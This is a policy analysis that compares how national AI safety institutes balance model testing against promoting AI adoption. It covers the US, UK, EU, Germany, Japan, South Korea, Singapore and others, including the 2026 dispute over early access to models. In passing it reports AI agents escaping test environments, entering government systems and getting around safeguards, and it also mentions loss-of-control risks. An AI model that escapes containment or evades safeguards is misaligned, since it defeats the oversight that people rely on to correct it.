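The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding capacity through a separate national AI laboratory. An outside organisation would run it under a long-term government contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The main advantage is that the laboratory could compete with AI companies for staff, which is hard for the institute because of federal pay limits. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example for a full version is the Software Engineering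 Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

The laboratory would evaluate models, look for security risks, develop standards and support both export promotion and export controls. This combined mandate would be broader than the institute's. An expanded safety institute would help to oversee the laboratory. Laboratory staff could have to judge whether a model was too dangerous to export while helping Commerce to sell American AI abroad. The proposal presents independence from commercial interests as an advantage of such laboratories, but this one's sponsor would be the Commerce Department, which would want exports to grow. Leaving export promotion to Commerce's trade officials would avoid this conflict and keep the laboratory's advantages in pay and recruitment.

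Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to have stronger powers over developers. She had already co-sponsored Republican Senator Todd Young's bill to write the institute into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Her October 2026 framework would have NIST set safety standards for the most advanced models, covering risks such as agents escaping secure test environments. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would have to report serious incidents, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

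The framework is a list of principles, not a bill. It doesn't specify how the rules would be enforced, though a committee aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. It includes support for defensive AI, the kind of adoption that most directly reduces risk. If NIST gained these powers while its safety institute still had orders to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, it would set rules for American developers while defending them against similar rules abroad. Foreign governments could reasonably ask whether its standards were strict enough, and developers could quote its arguments against foreign rules when objecting to NIST's own.

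## The United Kingdom: a security institute in a government that wants growth

Britain keeps safety testing and the promotion of AI in separate teams. The AI Security Institute does the testing, while other parts of government buy AI tools, build them and support British AI companies. The institute has much more money than its American counterpart and a stronger public record of finding flaws. However, it had a large budget from the start, so the separation doesn't explain its funding. The separation also didn't stop ministers from dropping some harms from the institute's remit in 2025, or protect the institute's early access to American models in 2026.

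### Who tests AI and who promotes it

Until July 2026, the institute and most of the teams promoting AI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes how the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then spread responsibility for technology policy across government. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI moved there too, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

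| Team or programme | Work | Home since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models, researches risks and safeguards, advises ministers | Cabinet Office |
| AI Taskforce (new) | Leads AI strategy, with growth and better public services among its aims | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Incubator for AI | Builds AI tools for the civil service | Unclear: AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office, but the incubator's parent, the Government Digital Service, went to the culture department |
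| Sovereign AI unit | Supports British AI companies, with up to £500 million | Not in the official list of changes |
| Assurance programme | Supports firms that test and certify AI, partly through an £11 million fund | Not in the official list of changes |

The Sovereign AI unit would fit well in the expanded business department, which now supports innovative firms. But in September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers still had nowhere to put parts of DSIT.

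Britain has therefore put the institute and the officials who promote AI in separate teams, but not in fully separate departments. Before the reorganisation, the institute shared a department with the teams promoting AI. It now shares one with the officials responsible for getting the civil service to use AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

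In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Her dual role is an easy way to bring test results to the people planning the government's use of AI. It also ties her to a body that ministers will judge partly by growth, although her job there is to advise on security.

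### The renaming of February 2025

Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in 2023 to study threats such as AI-assisted chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. It also asked the institute to study social harms, including the manipulation of public opinion and bias in systems used by transport and emergency services. The institute invited applications for research grants on these subjects.

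When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name, the government said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) gives the official reasons. Kyle said that a government's main job was to keep its citizens safe, and that the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That may be a fair description of its priorities, but the institute had also worked on social harms, and the government did not tell Meyer who would take over monitoring bias.

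Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that bias, discrimination and invasion of privacy were well-established harms of AI. He warned that the government could fail to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute.

His warning still looked relevant in September 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that the government had concentrated on the benefits for growth while taking important steps against some risks, especially to national security. If bias had stayed in its remit, the institute could have measured how often such systems treat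 people unfairly, though it could not have closed the legal gaps, because it can't regulate anyone or compensate victims.

When the government renamed the institute, it also promised that the institute would drive the uptake of AI. But by dropping bias from the institute's work, the government made its tests less useful to some adopters. A council choosing software to sort benefit claims, for example, has more reason to worry about unfair treatment than about biological weapons.

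Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control, but later events don't support this. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

A year before the renaming, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that British policy took too narrow a view of AI safety. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. The government's 2025 changes gave more attention to opportunities and security but less to societal risks.

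### Testing a company's models while seeking its help

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's Claude models could improve public services and support scientific research. The government would also plan for changes in the workforce using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Meyer notes that the agreement was not exclusive and that the announcement mentioned no financial terms. The government's press release credited the agreement to the Sovereign AI unit. Agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

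An agreement to explore can lead to a purchase. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its GOV.UK website, which would first help people looking for work. The institute had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, so the government was asking the same company for both help with public services and early access to its models.

This could weaken the testing if ministers who had announced a project with a company wanted to avoid embarrassing findings about its models. A company might also offer early access in the hope of winning contracts, or cite the institute's tests to reassure officials even if the tests were unrelated to the planned use.

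So far, little suggests that the agreement has led either side to favour the other. Anthropic has since credited the institute with finding flaws in its models. Anthropic also later withheld a new model from the institute, so the agreement did not guarantee access. However, if the institute quietly softened a report, there might be no public record of it.

Another tie to Anthropic has already caused a dispute. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. He accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that this was a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information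 from reaching the company. ARIA doesn't test Anthropic's models, but the same question would apply to anyone who moved between the institute and a developer.

The government could reduce the risk by keeping the institute's testers out of purchasing decisions and publishing the terms of every agreement with a developer. It could also write early access for testers into its contracts.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

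The institute has never had a legal right to see a model before release. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, despite the commitments companies made at Bletchley Park. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September 2026, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and gave the reason "Because they're American companies".

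Anthropic had already made its Mythos 5.1 model available to a group of American organisations without giving it to the institute. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The company said it was working with the American government to expand access to international partners as quickly as possible.

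On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Developers could again share models with the institute before release without defying the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The 17-day figure for the dispute's length is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably began earlier, because Anthropic had already withheld models and the American official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model.

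Even a short delay matters when testing has to happen before a model's release. The voluntary American scheme gives the US government access up to 30 days in advance. If British testers had to wait 17 of those days, they would have at most 13 left to find a flaw, tell the developer and check the fix.

The dispute also showed that the institute depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the American government. A developer willing to cooperate could still withhold a model because the White House had asked it to. Britain's division of labour made no difference, because the administration's stated reason would have applied equally to an institute that promoted adoption. That reason concerned the nationality of the companies and the security of American systems.

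A British law would only partly help. Parliament could require companies that sell a model in Britain to give testers access, but a company under pressure from Washington might delay selling there or not sell there at all. Someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack people in Britain. Britain's position would be stronger if American companies needed its market or American agencies needed its test results.

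### Two proposals from November 2026

The dispute led Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, to argue that the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to support Britain's assurance industry, which they value at more than £1 billion a year, with 12,500 jobs. They propose that the institute:

- keep developing Inspect, its free testing software, until it becomes the standard tool for assurance firms, public bodies and AI developers
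- help define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI systems in critical infrastructure, so that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service can certify the firms that qualify
- do research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, in partnership with ARIA

Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't want the institute to lead the deployment of AI in the public sector or become a research funder. They consider its technical staff its most important asset and warn against overstretching them. They acknowledge that supporting the assurance industry would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a political decision.

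This is a narrower kind of industry promotion than helping AI developers. Assurance firms earn money when customers want more testing, which gives them some interest in safety. But a firm can attract customers by being cheap and easy to satisfy. If ministers judged the institute by the growth of the assurance industry, it would have less reason to criticise lax firms or set requirements that many firms could not meet. Leaving certification to the accreditation service would reduce this conflict, though the institute would still help write the requirements.

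The benefits are also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government calculation that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. It was worth just over £1 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 60% every year. Their plan could also weaken the institute's main safety work, because it would free staff by shifting some effort away from testing models before release. A legal right of access would make that shift less necessary.

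A day later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for new laws, using the argument from trust. The committee says AI agents have damaged trust by escaping from tests, entering government systems and getting around safeguards, and that Britain must manage such risks better if it wants AI to spread through the economy.

Narayan stressed the link between trust and adoption to a parliamentary committee, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Ministers already accepted that link, and the disagreement is about how much law is needed to secure trust.

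The business committee praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal powers to obtain models or stop their release, no mandatory incident reporting, too little independent checking of companies' claims, and weak controls on the models that developers use internally. It wants new powers to be part of a wider system that includes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international agreement.

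The economic part of the argument is weaker. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It puts the gain at up to £38 billion in extra output each year, which matches the higher estimate, while the lower one implies about £12 billion. Neither figure measures how much of the gain depends on trust, and surveys suggest that more British firms lack a use for AI or the skills to adopt it than worry about regulation or ethics. But the case for legal access doesn't depend on growth, because a dangerous model can also harm people who never use it.

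The committee says elected ministers, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks are acceptable. The institute could remain a research body if it had the power to demand a model but ministers or a regulator decided whether to stop its release. If the institute also made that decision, it would become a regulator, and any later duty to promote adoption would be more dangerous. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, also calls for protection beyond the institute's advisory role.

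The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response would be due in January 2027. It had favoured a lighter approach in the spring, when Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. By September he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", he told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a letter (Narayan, 2026).

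Burnham gave a first answer on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The prime minister proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He said that the outside experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne welcomed the principles as similar to those of his committee. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation before Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, not as a promise of British legislation. They also don't specify what the institute could do if a company refused to cooperate.

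### What separation has protected

The British institute's clearest advantage over its American counterpart is its budget. Comparisons by Transformer and the Associated Press imply that it receives roughly $80–90 million a year, and it has a much larger staff. It also doesn't have to spend any of that money on adoption projects. But the government committed £100 million to the institute's forerunner in 2023, before adoption became a common goal for such bodies. A country that cared more about AI safety might both fund its institute well and keep it free of other tasks.

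By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, about one a month since its launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that safety institutes and independent evaluators elsewhere use Inspect. The number of models tested is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were or how many results are public. Finding vulnerabilities is better evidence of useful work, though the institute's budget may have contributed more to that than its mandate did.

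The institute has also been able to give a public warning. The government published the institute directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the day after they signed it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody could reliably show they would work on more powerful systems. The American institute, by contrast, was told in June to pause some of its public reports. But Burnham was already preparing to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda, and he used the letter to support his case. A warning about a system that the government had just bought would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

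The institute's largest known loss of safety work since 2023 came when ministers openly ended its research on bias. Competition from adoption projects for staff or money played no part in that decision, and ministers kept most adoption work outside the institute. No law stops them from changing the remit again. The Cabinet Office now has to get the civil service to use AI quickly, and its own security institute employs some of the government's best AI engineers. The Cabinet Office could lend them to adoption projects without changing the institute's name, official purpose or budget.

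## Combined mandates in the European Union, Germany, Asia and elsewhere

Most other AI safety institutes work close to officials who promote AI, but governments have divided the two jobs in different ways. The European Union gives one office both the power to fine AI developers and the task of funding European AI. Germany has not decided how far its new institute's work should extend beyond risks. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have tied their institutes to organisations that develop or promote technology. There are no public data on whether adoption work has taken staff away from safety work in any of these places, or on how much the institutes' testing has raised adoption.

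### The European Union: one office, six units

The European Commission created the AI Office by an internal decision in January 2024, months before the AI Act entered into force. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency. The decision made it responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and for speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI for the sake of competitiveness and growth. According to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, the office's mission is to support "those building Europe's AI future".

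The office's safety powers are much stronger than those of an advisory institute. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrections and impose fines, as Gao explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

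The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff in six units, with a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. EUbusiness described most of the units' tasks when the office opened.

| Unit | Main work | Goal it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Investigates breaches of the AI Act and administers penalties | Safety |
| AI Safety | Identifies the risks of very capable models, and ways to test for and reduce them | Safety |
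| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and development, and coordinates the GenAI4EU programme | Scientific use and industry promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Coordinates AI strategy and encourages the uptake of AI | Adoption support |
| AI for Societal Good | Runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Scientific and public use |
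| AI in Health and Life Science | Supports AI in medicine and biology | Scientific and public use |

Four of the six units therefore mainly support research or the use of AI. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, or about 29% of the office if its total was still around 125. That is a small team to supervise every major developer selling in Europe, though it doesn't have to spend time persuading companies to grant access.

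The units have different tasks, but the founding decision doesn't require them to be kept separate. One director leads all six, and no unit has a legally protected budget or an independent right to publish. The AI Act requires officials to protect companies' trade secrets, which limits what investigators can tell colleagues who award research funding. But the Act doesn't stop the Commission from moving posts from testing to funding.

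The two goals can conflict in GenAI4EU, which funds the development of European AI models and their use in industry. If a company that benefits from the programme trains a large enough model, it falls under the rules for advanced models, and the office then has to supervise a company it has supported. Carrigan's later research found that American agencies did worse when they had to take conflicting stances towards the same companies, as the office would here. The problem is limited for now because American and Chinese companies build most of the models that the strictest rules cover.

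Other adoption work can make supervision easier. According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*, the office also gives companies advice and access to testing resources such as AI Factories (public computing centres) and European Digital Innovation Hubs. A small company that tests its product with these resources may find a fault before a customer does.

The office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it uses them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Gao reports that he urged the office to use its powers more actively. But the break-in happened before those powers took effect, so it is weak evidence about the office's mandate.

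The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Legislators made that decision and could have made it just as easily if the AI Office had worked only on safety.

### Germany: risks, opportunities and an unsettled remit

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, which opened in Berlin on 31 August. No dedicated law governs it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the first phase as a "virtual" institute that draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers cybersecurity, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety more broadly.

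Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that the two agencies are studying what leading models can do in cyberattacks and, increasingly, the danger of losing control of the models. A day after the opening, the government had announced neither a budget nor staff numbers, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

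The government has said from the start that it wants to better assess both opportunities and risks, as dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* reported. In a second phase, the institute is to evaluate the opportunities that advanced models bring to Germany and share its security findings with business and civil society. Evaluating opportunities could mean only measuring how much a model helps a hospital or factory, which would use the institute's testing skills, but it could also grow into a duty to get hospitals and factories to use the model. The official announcement does not distinguish between the two.

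Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, wants a narrow remit. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) would have the institute only do research and brief the government on advanced models, concentrating on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only a team of world-class experts can evaluate models on equal terms with the companies that build them.
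2. Such experts want an ambitious technical mission, and developers give access to unreleased models voluntarily when they gain from the testers' skill.
3. Extra subjects would blur the mission and make it easier for politicians to use the institute for their own purposes.
4. Other parts of government should therefore handle competitiveness and data centres, and ask the institute for technical advice when they need it.

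The association wants at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, released in stages as the institute hires suitable people. It also wants the institute to stay out of employment, consumer and data protection, and AI ethics. Bitkom (2026) defended this in its response to the government's decision, saying that other bodies already handle those subjects competently.

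Bitkom's members include AI companies, which have an interest in a public tester that ignores workplace and consumer harms. But the association turned down the chance to have a well-funded institute work for German competitiveness, which makes its warning about a blurred mission more credible.

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) favour a broad remit. According to Wählisch, it would extend to privacy, ethics and human oversight, and to the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. The researchers developed a concept with colleagues in Oxford, in Freiburg and at the CISPA cybersecurity centre. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* gives the guiding principle as "not to slow down, but to enable". Kevin Baum, one of the concept's developers, fears that another free-standing centre would add to fragmentation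 and wants an umbrella organisation that connects standards bodies, AI developers, German industry, researchers and public authorities.

The DFKI group proposes two extensions, and a government could accept the first without the second. The first, studying more kinds of harm, is still safety work and would make the institute's tests more useful to an employer or a hospital choosing a system. The second, connecting German industry with developers, is closer to adoption support.

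Much depends on whether other German authorities can test AI themselves. A data protection authority can order a company to change a system, but it may have no staff who can test how a new model handles personal data. Bitkom proposes that other officials consult the institute. This would help, but it would also take up the experts' time, so the institute would need a way to refuse requests.

Pralle and colleagues see a more immediate problem in the choice of hosts. The Bundesnetzagentur coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany and supervises products that no authority covered before (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A developer might fear that if it showed the institute an unreleased model, the agency would use what it learned to ask the Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with its hosts, without details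 about particular developers.

Strict separation between the institute and its host agencies would reassure companies but make it harder to act on a warning. Wählisch wants a formal route from evaluation to action, including rules on when the institute must involve its host agencies or the AI Office, and strict separation would block that route when it is most needed. Germany could reduce the conflict by telling developers in advance which dangers the institute must report and to whom, though some developers might then refuse access.

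Pralle and colleagues also recommend turning the institute into a state-owned limited company, like Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. With the right legislation, such a company could pay experts more than the civil service does and carry money over between years. It would not be independent, because the government could appoint its director and give it instructions.

Economic goals have already come up in the contest over the institute's location. Saarland's government offered to pay the institute's rent for a time and presented the bid as part of the state's transition to a technology economy. The federal government reportedly chose Berlin because it is close to ministries, but has not decided on a site for the second phase.

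### Japan: a safety institute in an IT promotion agency

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency runs examinations for IT engineers, works on cybersecurity and helps companies use digital technology. About ten ministries and other government bodies help oversee the institute.

The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed in May 2025, set the policy within which the institute now works, though it did not create the institute. The act established an AI headquarters led by the prime minister. The act's principles include raising Japan's international competitiveness and preventing misuse through measures such as transparency. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved. Companies have a duty to cooperate,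 but the act contains no penalties.

In December 2025 the cabinet adopted its first plan under the act, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. In the plan, the government also promised to strengthen the institute, whose staff of about 30 it intended to double. A law that favours adoption can therefore coexist with more money for safety, as we would expect if the argument from political survival is right. But the government was also worried about AI's risks, so it might have expanded the institute anyway.

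The institute develops evaluation methods, writes guidance and works with its counterparts abroad. Its 2024 evaluation guide covers ten aspects of a system, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, security and data quality. In 2025 it set up working groups with companies to decide how to test AI in fields such as health care and robotics.

These groups serve both safety and adoption. For example, a test that detects whether an AI system will confuse two patients' records protects patients and helps a hospital choose a system. But this work leaves a small staff less time to study the dangerous abilities of the most advanced models. The institute is better known for its guides and tools than for test results on named models. Its work with industry could explain this, but so could its lack of power to demand access to models.

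### South Korea: safety tasks in a law about growth

South Korea wrote its institute's tasks into law. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute that:

- defines and analyses risks
- studies safety policy
- develops evaluation criteria, methods and safety technology
- works on standards and with other countries
- supports the act's safety requirements for very large AI systems

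None of these tasks is to promote adoption. Other articles of the same act direct the government to support research, help companies introduce AI, favour small businesses and encourage data centres. Most of that work falls to the science ministry, which also oversees the institute, so the minister has a combined mandate even though the institute's own mandate covers only safety.

The institute opened in November 2024, before the act passed, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded body that develops AI technology. It planned to have about 30 staff. At the launch, its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, described it as a partner for Korean companies rather than a regulator, and said it would reduce the risks holding back their competitiveness. Major Korean developers joined its consortium of companies, universities and research bodies.

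Developers whose systems took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the minister, who can order an investigation and corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would hardly deter a large developer, but an order to stop an unsafe practice might.

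An evaluation of a model from Kakao, a Korean internet company, shows how safety results can also promote an industry. The institute tested the model in 2025 with a telecoms standards association, and the ministry announced that it was safer than models of similar size from Meta and Mistral. Such a comparison helps buyers if the testers chose the tests fairly. It is also good publicity for a domestic company, so the institute should be just as willing to publish results in which a Korean model comes last.

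### Singapore: testing as part of industrial policy

Singapore has been using AI tests to support adoption for longer than any other country. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecoms and media companies and has a legal duty to develop the same industries. In 2022 it introduced AI Verify, a set of tests and questions that companies can use to check their AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. A year later it released the software for anyone to use and set up a foundation to maintain it. The foundation's leading members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. In 2024 IMDA added a tool for testing language models.

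Singapore's government gave the role of safety institute to a separate body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj note. IMDA and the National Research Foundation had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. As the safety institute, it studies testing, safe model design, ways to identify AI-generated content, and governance. Neither the centre nor AI Verify can force a developer to hand over a model.

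In Singapore, university researchers study the science of AI safety, while IMDA, an industry authority, turns tests into tools for companies. The researchers don't have to recruit businesses, and their university gives them some independence from ministers. But IMDA helps fund the centre, so it could steer the research towards problems that matter to industry.

In IMDA's 2025 assurance pilot, 17 organisations that used AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms to test real applications in settings such as hospitals and banks. The testers found that general benchmarks rarely measured what the organisations needed to know. They had to work out with each organisation what could go wrong, write new test cases, and have people check the grades that AI systems gave the applications' answers.

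The pilot provides better evidence on how to test an application than on whether testing increases adoption, because its participants were already using or preparing to use AI and there was no comparison group without testing. Singapore could learn more by recording how many organisations change, delay or abandon an application after testing. If very few do, the tests are probably too easy or the participants unusually careful.

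### India, Canada, Australia and China

These four countries also place safety work near AI promotion, but most do not give the safety body its own adoption programme.

| Country | Year | Host | Safety tasks | Adoption tasks | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission of the electronics and IT ministry, with universities and research institutes as partners | Research and tools for problems such as bias and deepfakes, with attention to Indian languages and conditions | No separate programme, but the mission also funds computing power, start-ups and applications | None |
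| Canada | 2024 | Innovation ministry, with research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation | Research on the risks of advanced AI, testing and international work | None at its founding; other programmes help firms adopt AI | None |
| Australia | 2025 (announced) | Industry department | Technical assessments, advice on gaps in the law, work with regulators and other countries | No separate programme; the department's National AI Centre helps firms adopt AI | None of its own; existing regulators enforce the law |
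| China | 2025 | Network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies | International exchange on safety, with research and testing by members | "Development" is in its name, and several members build AI | None; the internet regulator can require security assessments |

Canada put C$50 million over five years into its AI safety institute as part of a C$2.4 billion package that mostly paid for computing power and adoption. Computing centres cost far more than researchers, so the institute's small share doesn't mean that safety received too little. The package shows that a government can fund both safety and adoption without giving them to the same staff.

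Tim Ayres, the Australian minister responsible, presented the institute as a response to "two sides" of AI, the large opportunities and the need to protect people from malign uses (Dudley-Nicholson, *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*). He also expected it to ensure that companies obeyed the law, which an advisory body cannot do alone. Microsoft and the country's trade unions both welcomed the plan. Their shared support might not last once the institute has to recommend a law that only one of them wants.

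China's AI Safety and Development Association is the hardest of the four to compare with a safety institute. It began as a network for leading Chinese institutions to speak to foreign counterparts, not as a government laboratory. Some members test models, but they also have their own interests as developers or state advisers. The association's name includes both safety and development, with no indication of which takes priority.

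### One body, separate units or separate bodies

Governments have chosen between three basic arrangements, although several countries mix them.

| Arrangement | Examples | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with both goals | US institute, Singapore's IMDA | The US institute kept testing but stopped publishing full evaluations of individual American models; IMDA produced widely available tools and tests of real applications | Staff time for each goal, and the number of systems that failed tests |
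| One body with separate units | EU AI Office | The safety and compliance units have their own staff and strong legal powers | Results of enforcement, and any effect of the funding programmes on it |
| Separate bodies or teams | Britain, Canada, South Korea | Britain has the largest budget and has found many flaws, but ministers narrowed its remit; South Korea's law protects its institute's safety tasks | A way to separate the effect of the mandate from those of money and political support |

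The evidence is too limited to rank the arrangements. Only about a dozen institutes exist, and they differ in budget, age and legal powers as well as mandate. The AI Office's access to models comes from its powers as a regulator, and it would have the same access if it funded no research.

A country's place in the table also depends on whether one considers only its safety institute or also the bodies around it. South Korea's institute has only safety tasks, but it belongs to an organisation that develops AI and answers to a ministry that promotes it. Singapore separates its safety researchers from its industry authority, but that authority publishes the best-known tests.

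France has tried another form of separation. According to Wählisch, its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security is not a separate legal entity but brings together four organisations with experience in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. This is cheap to set up, and each member keeps its existing staff and tasks. But each member also has other priorities, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is responsible if an important test is never done.

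The Commission could make its use of separate units easier to judge by publishing which of the developers it supervises have received money from its programmes. Outsiders could then check whether it was slower to investigate those developers, although there may be too few of them for a reliable comparison.

### Do countries with few frontier developers need something different?

Some people think the debate over combined mandates matters mainly to countries with frontier AI companies. Most countries import their models. They can't change how a developer trains a model, and they are unlikely to be able to test it before release if even Britain can lose access for weeks. On this view, these countries would do better to leave the search for dangerous capabilities to others and have their own institutes help hospitals, schools and small businesses use AI well.

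This argument is partly about staffing. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), most of the early institutes, particularly the American and British ones, set out to advance the science of AI safety themselves, partly because the field was so new. If that takes at least 20 specialists, an institute with 30 staff would have at most ten people left for other work, compared with at most 230 at an institute with 250. A small country that copied the British model might produce weaker versions of existing tests and neglect the problems that only it can study.

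Some safety problems are local. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which several institutes tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A developer in California has less reason to fix this than a government whose citizens speak those languages.

An institute can also bring commercial benefits to a country that imports models. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued in 2024 that an Indian institute could help counteract burdensome regulation and make it easier for products to meet the requirements of different markets. Compatible tests would save an Indian software company from repeating the same checks for each country. Resisting regulation, however, would give the institute a reason to find existing safeguards good enough.

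The main reply is that a dangerous model can harm a country that didn't build it. Criminals can use a foreign model to attack a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in New York. Pralle and colleagues warn that until Germany builds its own capacity, its ability to anticipate such risks depends on what foreign institutes are willing to share. Those institutes may keep a finding secret, or may never test whether a model can exploit the software that runs another country's power grid.

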